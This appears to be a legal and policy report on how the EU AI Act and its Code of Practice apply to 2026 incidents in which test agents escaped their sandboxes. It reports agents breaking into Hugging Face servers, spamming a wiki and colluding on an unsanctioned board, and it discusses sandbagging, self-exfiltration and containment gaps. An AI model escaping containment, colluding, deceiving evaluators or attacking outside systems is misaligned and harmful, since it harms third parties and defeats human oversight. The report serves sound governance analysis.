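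### The dispute of October 2026

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises lawyers' position that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. But a Commission official, quoted in Italian by Punto Informatico, said that although the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face".

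In September, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, complained that it does not cover research and development or tests, and that this leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this. He told AFP, in a report carried by Boursorama, that the Act can apply to any provider "from the testing phase" if a loss of control has consequences for the European internal market.

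Regnier's version may go further than the official's. If the Act starts to apply only when the agent gets out, the AI Office could examine how OpenAI responded and whether it reported in time. If an escape brings the testing phase itself under the Act, the AI Office could also examine the warnings OpenAI's staff had in May and June and the decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July.

The wording favours the lawyers. Article 2(8) makes an exception for real-world testing but not for tests that go wrong. The Commission could reply that breaking into a stranger's server isn't a "testing activity" and so falls outside the exclusion. That is a fair point about ordinary language, but even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the Commission still needs a basis in Article 2(1) for applying the Act to the model, and an effect on the EU market isn't one of those listed. The Act's definition of systemic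 risk does refer to a significant impact on the Union market, but it describes the risks that a provider must manage once the Act covers its model.

The other provision that might apply is Article 2(1)(c), which covers output used in the Union. An agent's commands count as output under the Act, and some of the posts and commands in the 2026 incidents ended up on European sites. But it is hard to say that anyone in Europe *used* them. Helmut Leitner, the Austrian host of the wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages, was a victim of the output. This provision also applies to AI systems and would not by itself trigger the duties for models.

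The European Commission's publications do little to settle whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. *Scope and objectives*, a set of public answers about the Act, states that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to it. But the same document lists escape from human control among the systemic risks that providers of advanced models have to assess and mitigate.

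Purpose gives the Commission a better argument. Article 1 commits the Act both to a high level of protection against the harmful effects of AI and to supporting innovation. The exclusions serve innovation by letting companies experiment without paperwork, on the assumption that an experiment stays in the laboratory. When it doesn't, the people whose servers it damages get nothing from the exclusion, and a test with the safeguards switched off may be more dangerous to them than the finished product. Benifei himself says that the Act anticipated loss-of-control incidents. But he and his colleagues are also asking for amendments to close what they call legislative gaps, which suggests that they don't expect interpretation alone to do it. (Politicians who want an amendment do have a reason to make the gap look large.)

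Even if one accepts the officials' reading, it works better for some duties than for others. The deadline for an incident report can run from the agent's escape, but a company cannot go back and evaluate the model before the test that went wrong. If the Act did not apply at the time, fining the company for a missing evaluation would punish it for breaking a rule that did not yet bind it, and EU courts require penalties to have a clear legal basis. The Commission would be much safer applying this reading only to reporting and corrective measures.

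### One breach, two models

The July breach involved a released model and an unreleased one, so the two readings lead to different answers for different parts of it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, a day after the escape and two days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's live systems. Assuming that OpenAI launched it in the EU on the same day, the pre-release exclusion no longer applied to tests of GPT-5.6 Sol when its agent ran code on a Hugging Face production worker. The AI Office can therefore apply the Act to that part of the breach without relying on the officials' theory.

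Under the guidelines' lifecycle approach, the Act can cover the version under test even though customers never had it, because both versions presumably come from the same pre-training run and OpenAI did all the later work itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But if the Act didn't cover such versions, a provider could take any model out of its scope by changing the model's settings before a dangerous test.

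| Model in the breach | Effect on the EU market? | Lawyers' reading | Commission officials' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | Yes | Act applies | Act applies |
| On the EU market | No | Act applies | Act applies |
| Unreleased | Yes | Act does not apply | Act applies, at least from the escape |
| Unreleased | No | Act does not apply | Act does not apply |

If only the internal research model had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had no obligations to the AI Office under the text of the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the actual incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The most obvious such case would be a breach by an unreleased model alone.

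The AI Office would still have two arguments that don't rest on the officials' theory. The first applies if OpenAI derived the research model from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market. Under the guidelines, the two would then count as one model, so a test of the research version would no longer be a test before market placement. OpenAI's training records would show whether the two share a pre-training run.

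The second argument concerns internal deployment. Andrš (2026) takes up the question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* because OpenAI's report gave an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the breach. She argues that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover models they use only in-house. A few OpenAI staff were already using the model. If they used it for ordinary work in the EU, OpenAI had arguably put it into service there, and later tests would fall outside the Article 2(8) exemption. If they used it only in California to run experiments, this argument fails.

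OpenAI first called the model "pre-release" but later said that it never meant to release it, and this change also affects which exemption might apply. A pre-release model fits Article 2(8) well. The phrase "prior to" market placement fits less naturally if no release was planned, so OpenAI might have to rely on Article 2(6) instead and show that the model served only scientific research. On a literal reading, though, Article 2(8) could still apply, because any testing of a model that is never released takes place before release.

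If the breach had affected no organisation in the EU, coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol would not change, because coverage under Article 2(1)(a) depends on where the provider supplies the model, not where the victims are. The victims' location could still affect whether the harm counts as a serious incident. For the research model, the officials' condition would not be met, and the model would fall outside the Act under both readings.

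An incident can also affect the EU market without having a victim in the EU. Hugging Face is a US company, yet the Commission official counted the attack on it, presumably because so many European developers rely on the site. By that standard, a break-in at an American cloud provider would probably count, but one at a small American firm with no European customers would not. In the first hours of an incident, a company may not know who depends on the systems its agents have entered, and so could not tell whether the Act applies. OpenAI's training run of 20 September is an easier case. The model was still in training and the agent only questioned an outside chatbot, so unless this affected the EU market, even the Commission's officials would have no ground for applying the Act.

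## Evaluating a model under the EU rules

Once the AI Act covers a model, its provider must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. Article 55 sets out these duties in a few lines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to follow the much longer procedure in the Code of Practice. The Code covers in detail what a test should reveal, but contains little about how a test might affect other people's computers.

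### The duties in Article 55

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Providers must include and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to get round the model's safeguards or provoke harmful behaviour. External evaluators still have no uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so providers largely have to judge for themselves what the state of the art is.

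Article 55(1)(b), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the development, market placement or use of the model. Because the provision mentions development, a provider has to consider what could go wrong in its own laboratory as well as what customers might do, at least for a model that the Act covers.

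Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This clearly applies when a thief copies a model's weights. It fits less well when the provider's own agent breaks into somebody else's servers, because the provision protects the model rather than outsiders. (Point (c) is the duty to report serious incidents.)

The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen particularly before the model first goes on the market, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Despite Virkkunen's remark about external experts, neither this recital nor Article 55(1)(a) makes outside testing compulsory in every case, though the Code sets a firmer requirement.

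### Who has signed the Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts whom the Commission appointed, wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission and the AI Board have approved the Code as a way for providers to show that they meet the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance under the Code's objectives, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

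In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Cyber Institute, Domyn, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Fastweb, Humane Technology, IBM, Lawise, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, re-inventa, ServiceNow, Virtuo Turing and WRITER. Most will probably never need the safety chapter. The chapter's chairs assumed while drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

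xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign at all. The Act binds Meta anyway, and the Commission has said that it will subject companies outside the Code to stricter controls, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. The Code also informs how the Commission judges whatever such a company does instead, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, though that doesn't show that they refused.

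### From the framework to the model report

A signatory begins by writing a safety and security framework for the models it is developing, selling or using. The framework defines risk tiers, based mainly on measurable capabilities, and the protection each tier requires. For example, one tier might cover models that can find known flaws in small programs, and the next might cover models that can break into a well-defended corporate network unaided. The signatory also has to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

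For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how they could lead to harm. It evaluates the model and uses the results, along with other evidence, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a simple rating such as "moderate".

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as a test that missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This applies to development as well as release, so the company could have to halt a training run after a bad result.

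| Step | What the company produces | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk tiers, planned safeguards, forecasts and a list of who is responsible | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release; then a yearly review, or sooner if problems arise | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of approval |
| Risk identification | List of systemic risks, with scenarios | Before release and at each new full assessment | AI Office, through the model report |
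| Evaluation | Test results and risk estimates | Lighter tests at chosen points throughout the model's life; full tests before release | AI Office, through the model report |
| Acceptance decision | Detailed justification, including the safety margin | Before going ahead with development, release or use | AI Office, through the model report |
| Model report | All of the above for one model, plus its safeguards and any outside evaluations | By release | AI Office |
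| Monitoring after release | Updated model report | Every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions; sooner if the justification no longer holds | AI Office, within five business days of approval |

The model report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check the company's interpretation of its results. A company acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. The model can then be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

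The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* notes that the AI Office must keep what it obtains under Article 55 confidential.

The model report is due at release, so a company may never have to write one for a model it uses only internally. Assuming OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, it had to submit a report on that model to the AI Office. But it did not need one for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, unless OpenAI's internal use of that model counted as placing it on the market.

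Monitoring runs from release until the company withdraws the model. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods that include watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. OpenAI's agents left traces in both kinds of place, on RubyGems and DseWiki. But the method is only an example, and the monitoring duty does not cover unreleased models. In July 2026 the AI Office showed signatories how to use data on real-world use in their risk assessments, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

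### Loss of control and cyber offence

Every signatory must assess four named risks, whatever else it finds. Two of them are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the harmful manipulation of people. The other two bear directly on the 2026 incidents:

- **Loss of control** covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence** covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious actors.

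The Hugging Face breach is closer to loss of control, though it doesn't fit either heading exactly. No malicious actor was using the models, and for several days nobody was reliably directing them. But OpenAI could presumably have switched its agents off once it knew what they were doing.

The Code's list of possible sources of risk matches what happened much more closely. It includes evading human oversight, colluding with other AI models, disregarding the legally protected interests of others, and poor infrastructure security. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board were doing something very like colluding. Because the Code lists such behaviour, a signatory would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

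The two risks also call for different tests. A hacking test measures how well a model attacks a target, which is evidence about cyber offence. To assess loss of control, the company needs to know whether the model stays within its limits while it works, including on tasks unrelated to hacking, such as the RubyGems agents' tasks.

### What makes an evaluation rigorous

The Code sets three standards for full evaluations. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. This requires enough test runs and a model that hasn't seen the answers in training. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside that setting. Reproducibility means other researchers can repeat the test and get consistent results.

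Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities (elicitation). They have to match what a likely attacker could achieve, for example by retraining the model or giving it better tools and more computing time. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

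Even a careful test may miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks out of its environment in one run out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of showing no breakouts, but the agent would break out around 100 times in a million runs.

The Code requires evaluations to meet a standard of external validity, but researchers also doubt that results carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific conditions of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher and vice-chair who helped draft the Code's safety chapter, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary, a situation she called "a mess".

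### When outside evaluators are necessary

Signatories must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience in testing models and suitable information security. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company.

One of the Code's two exceptions lets a company skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because companies usually build one to outperform the last.

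However, the reference model need not have gone through the Code's own assessment. The company can use any model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, if it knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. That last condition would be hard to meet if an agent running on that model later broke into somebody's servers.

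The other exception applies when a company has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception could become a common excuse if few organisations qualify.

Evaluators find it hard to be independent because they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic and potential conflicts of interest. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of an AI Office workshop on what evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve.

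After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### Who is responsible inside the company

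Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, identifies Measure 8.1, which divides the responsibility into four roles, as the part most in need of clarification. The Code presumes that a company meets the measure if it fills them as follows:

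- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research. They manage the risks and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

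The study interprets these roles using the measure's wording and purpose, the surrounding law, and practice in other safety-critical industries. It also offers companies a detailed checklist. Under Measure 8.2, the board must ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and report concerns without punishment.

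This division could leave no independent person with clear authority to stop a test. The head of research is responsible for the risk but also wants the results, and the Code gives the independent chief risk officer no explicit power to stop a run. The AI Office could use Commitment 8 to ask which OpenAI executive was responsible for letting hacking tests continue after the warnings of June and July, and whether anyone outside research had the chance to object.

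### When the test itself causes harm

Making a test more informative also makes it more dangerous. To elicit a model's capabilities well, testers remove safeguards and add tools and computing time, which leaves the sandbox as the main barrier. They also have a reason to weaken the sandbox for the sake of external validity, because a test network with no internet connection doesn't closely resemble the real world.

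Samwald and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They tell signatories to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access and to protect the evaluation accordingly, but they mean risks to the model. Commitment 6, on cybersecurity, likewise concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Each signatory must name the attackers it will defend against, including groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also defend against insiders, which in the Code include AI models.

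The Code calls for sandboxes as a defence against self-exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights out of the company. An agent can attack another company without doing that, because the model keeps running on the developer's servers and only its commands leave. Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes weights much harder to copy out, since those of a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes. The same limit would barely slow an agent that is sending a few lines of attack code.

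The sandbox measure also does not apply to some models, because a model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it makes less sense for break-ins, since the Toronto researchers' worm ran on downloadable models.

The Code requires background checks on contractors who might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage access to them. External evaluators must have appropriate information security protocols. The Code does not require a developer to inspect an evaluator's firewall settings before a test, or an evaluator to report an escape to the developer promptly. Either step might have helped with the misconfiguration at Irregular.

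One provision could make an escape harder to spot. To protect the integrity of external evaluations, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This is reasonable because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them. But Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing past runs, and under this rule a developer could not do the same for an external evaluation without the evaluator's permission. A contract could solve the problem by letting the developer search the runs only for signs of an escape.

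### Could a provider follow the Code and still have a breach?

A company could carry out every specific security measure, hire a qualified evaluator and still suffer a breach because somebody left an internet connection open. The Code's security measures contain no specific rule that companies must isolate test environments from outside systems, and none on how to check that isolation. By contrast, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "enforceable containment" among the matters that regulation needs to cover.

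The AI Office could still rely on the Code's general commitments. Signatories must put appropriate safety measures in place throughout a model's life, and "appropriate" means at least suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk. They have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. The AI Office could argue that running a hacking test on a model with reduced safeguards, in a poorly isolated environment, can't be an appropriate way to manage the risk of loss of control. That seems a reasonable basis for judging a company's conduct, but a first, honest configuration mistake would be a weak case for it.

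Repeated warnings would make a stronger case. Under the Code, a near miss may be a reason to review the framework and update the model report if it suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. If the Act covered at least one of the models involved, the AI Office could ask why the warnings OpenAI's staff had from May onwards did not lead to a new assessment before testing resumed.

### Who chooses the thresholds

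Under the Code, the company that builds a model also defines the risk tiers, decides what counts as acceptable and judges when it has tested enough. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies can present value judgements as technical findings, which gives outsiders nothing to contest. She thinks more access for the AI Office wouldn't solve this, because its staff would still be checking companies against the companies' own definitions.

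Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. This is a defensible choice that errs on the side of overstating the danger, but another company could count refusals as failures and make its model look much safer. OpenAI also released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurement can't determine how much loss of monitoring is tolerable.

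Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where companies have to make such judgements. Companies would state what they chose at each point and why, but the AI Office would not prescribe the answer. It could then see which companies are outliers and challenge them. GovAI finds a similar problem in tests for biological risk, where companies' results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

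There is a case for leaving companies some discretion, since they know their models best and a fixed standard could soon be out of date. Martino Lena herself thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target while the technology changes so fast. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, but a badly chosen test could still stay in it through several generations of models. Companies that had to pass a known test would also have a reason to train their models to pass it.

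That discretion already has limits. Signatories must justify their tiers, state the conditions under which their reasoning would fail, and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office. The Office has begun to use its powers here, and its first requests for information included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler. It has also tried to narrow the use of "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer discount a danger because rival models already pose it. Companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

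The taxonomy would mainly add comparability and public scrutiny to this, which seems worth a modest amount of paperwork. It would not by itself stop a company from making a bad choice and explaining it well. Martino Lena suggests building it on the Code's existing stages, from risk identification to monitoring after release. It would need another entry for environment breaches, covering when a company halts a test after an agent escapes and what it must fix before restarting.

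## Filing a serious incident report with the EU AI Office

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. According to *Recital 115* (ai-act-law.eu), the duty arises when "the development or use of the model" causes the incident.

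The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, so it has no fixed deadline, but it would struggle to justify to the AI Office taking much longer than its competitors. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, did not postpone it, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

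### The four kinds of harm

The test for a serious incident in Article 3(49) has two parts. An AI system must have had an "incident or malfunctioning", and this must have caused one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official interpretation of the definition. The draft covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and expressly excludes general-purpose models. But the same definition applies to both, so the draft is still a useful guide to how the Commission understands it.

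The first part of the test is easy to meet. The Act doesn't define "incident", and the draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include "unexpected system behaviour", which would describe an agent that leaves its test environment. The incident must also have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient suffers.

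The draft also limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit is aimed at unexpected errors by users, and in a test the provider is usually the user. So a company whose agent did damage during a test seems to have only a weak argument that the limit excludes the incident because testing isn't the system's intended purpose.

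Limb (a) covers **death or serious harm to health**. Under the Commission's draft, serious harm includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, temporary loss of a bodily function and psychological illness that keeps someone from everyday activities.

Limb (b) covers **critical infrastructure** and requires "a serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, operators have to rebuild physical infrastructure or cannot reliably restore essential records that were lost. If an agent cut off a city's electricity for two days, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible, so it would be reportable only if it also caused another listed harm, such as a death when medical equipment failed. Wiping a hospital's patient records could qualify if the hospital had no usable backup.

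**Fundamental rights** fall under limb (c), which covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Unlike the other limbs, it doesn't contain the word "serious", so read literally, it could cover the unlawful disclosure of one person's data. The Commission's draft counts only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Most of its examples concern discrimination, but one involves an insurance tool that infers people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases without their consent. The limit is sensible, but "large scale" isn't in the Act, and a court could read the limb more broadly.

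Limb (d) covers **serious harm to property or the environment**. Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The cost of repair isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. These tests work well enough for a car or a machine but are hard to apply to computer data, because a company's private code has no purchase price and remains fully usable after somebody copies it. For environmental damage, the draft's criteria are extent, duration and reversibility.

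All four limbs require actual harm. A near miss doesn't trigger a report.

### From AI systems to AI models

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of an AI *system*, while Article 55 places the duty to report one on the provider of a *model*. A provider could therefore argue that a model on its own can't have a serious incident. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models resolve this by applying the same list of harms to an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model.

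Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) bases reporting on whether "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the harm. The company therefore doesn't have to work out before reporting whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it. This is useful for agents, which always combine the two.

The Commission's guidelines also extend the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the copying of the model's weights. The Commission reasons that such breaches may affect the provider's duties to reduce systemic risks and secure the model. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting these breaches.

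This added category matters most for environment breaches, because an agent can break into a company's systems without injuring anyone or destroying anything. It also has the weakest legal basis, because Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity and, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that a break-in causing none of the four harms isn't a serious incident.

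A signatory would struggle to win that argument. The Code's recitals, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, commit signatories to interpreting the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance, and the guidelines state the AI Office's view on this point. The argument is stronger for a company that hasn't signed the Code, because the guidelines aren't binding and the company never promised to follow them.

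Neither the guidelines nor Commitment 9 explains when a cybersecurity breach is "serious". An attack by the model fits the guidelines' phrase "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", though the phrase could be read as meaning only attacks on the provider. The Code's wording about the model's involvement covers attacks by the model more naturally.

### How providers look for incidents

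To find incidents, signatories must consider the Code's suggested methods for monitoring released models and must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, companies that build on their models and other third parties how to report an incident, either to the signatory or to the authorities.

A well-publicised channel might have helped in some of the 2026 incidents, but a victim can use it only after working out whose model was responsible.

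Most of these sources are also outside the company, so they would have been little help in finding break-ins like Anthropic's, where the evidence was in the company's own test records. Commitment 9 does cover development as well as release, and companies must give its processes enough resources for the severity of the incident. The Code's recitals add that companies must keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because by the time they learn of an incident the evidence may be scattered or overwritten. A company that deletes its test logs after a week would struggle to meet that standard. Companies must keep the information they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

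### What the report contains

The initial report must cover seven points:

- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately
- what harm it caused, and to whom
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material shows the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It also covers related patterns from monitoring after release, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about near misses from the report, but only after a serious incident has occurred.

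A company reports to the best of its knowledge and notes what it doesn't yet know. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident. The company may redact only what other EU law requires it to redact.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template whose fields follow these points, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Providers submit the report through EU SEND, which protects the confidentiality and integrity of documents, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, suggests that the template lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three.

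The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code's recitals contain the same assurance. act legal compares this with data protection law, where notifying a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

The assurance also doesn't promise immunity. If a company writes in its root cause analysis that it left a firewall port open, the AI Office can presumably use that fact in an investigation. Companies will therefore probably have lawyers review every sentence before they file a report.

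### The deadlines

The table compares the Code's deadlines with those in Article 73, a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems.

| Type of harm | Code: initial report to the AI Office | Article 73: report to national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including copying of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
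| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" across several EU countries | No separate category | 2 days |

The deadlines are probably in calendar days, because the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. They apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which Commitment 9 doesn't define.

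A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a cyberattack. This may be because an attack could still be spreading, and an early warning lets other organisations protect themselves.

The five-day deadline applies whether a model copies out its own weights or an outsider steals them. The Code's definition covers "access or transfer", so a model that got into the secure storage holding its weights could trigger a report even if it never sent them anywhere.

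While the incident remains unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no limit on how long that may take, so a company could keep an incident open for a year before the 60 days began.

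A company can cover several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, but the deadline for the first incident still applies. A company whose agents attacked a dozen websites in the same week might therefore be able to file a single report.

### When the company becomes aware

Under the Code, each deadline runs from when the company becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The same sentence requires a report even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so reporting doesn't depend on confirming the cause. It is less clear what happens when the company isn't yet sure its model was involved.

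In a hypothetical case set in March 2027, a signatory is running a hacking test on a model that the Act covers, and an agent breaks into a software company in Belgium.

- On 1 March, an automated alert shows unusual traffic leaving the test environment.
- On 4 March, engineers find the Belgian company's passwords in files the agent stored.
- On 18 March, the two companies compare their logs and confirm that the agent was responsible.
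- On 20 May, the signatory finishes its repairs and new safeguards, which resolves the incident.

Assuming that the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the company files each report on the last permitted day, the calendar looks like this:

| Step | Aware at the first alert (1 March) | Aware at reasonable suspicion (4 March) | Aware at confirmed cause (18 March) |
|---|---|---|---|
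| Initial report, within 5 days | 6 March | 9 March | 23 March |
| First update, within 4 weeks | 3 April | 6 April | 20 April |
| Second update, within 4 weeks | 1 May | 4 May | 18 May |
| Final report, within 60 days of resolution | 19 July | 19 July | 19 July |

The choice of starting point can move the deadline for the initial report by up to 17 days, which is more than the 13 days between the Code's shortest and longest deadlines for that report. The final report's deadline depends only on when the company resolves the incident.

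The middle column is the best reading. If only confirmed knowledge counted, the Code's words about reasonable suspicion would have little effect, and companies would gain time by investigating slowly. The alert on 1 March, however, could have had many harmless explanations. If every such alert started a deadline, the AI Office would receive many false alarms. The Code accepts incomplete reports, so a company that reports on reasonable suspicion can correct or complete its account later.

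The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't define "aware". Its reporting form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when somebody detected the incident and for the "awareness date of reportability". This suggests that the Commission accepts a gap between noticing a problem and realising that it is reportable. A company could exploit that gap by letting its lawyers take weeks to decide whether an incident is reportable.

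Commitment 9 also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If the engineers found the passwords on a Thursday and the legal department heard about it the following Tuesday, the company might claim that it became aware on the Tuesday. But the five days would run out that same Tuesday if counted from the engineers' discovery. The safest approach is to count from when the engineers knew.

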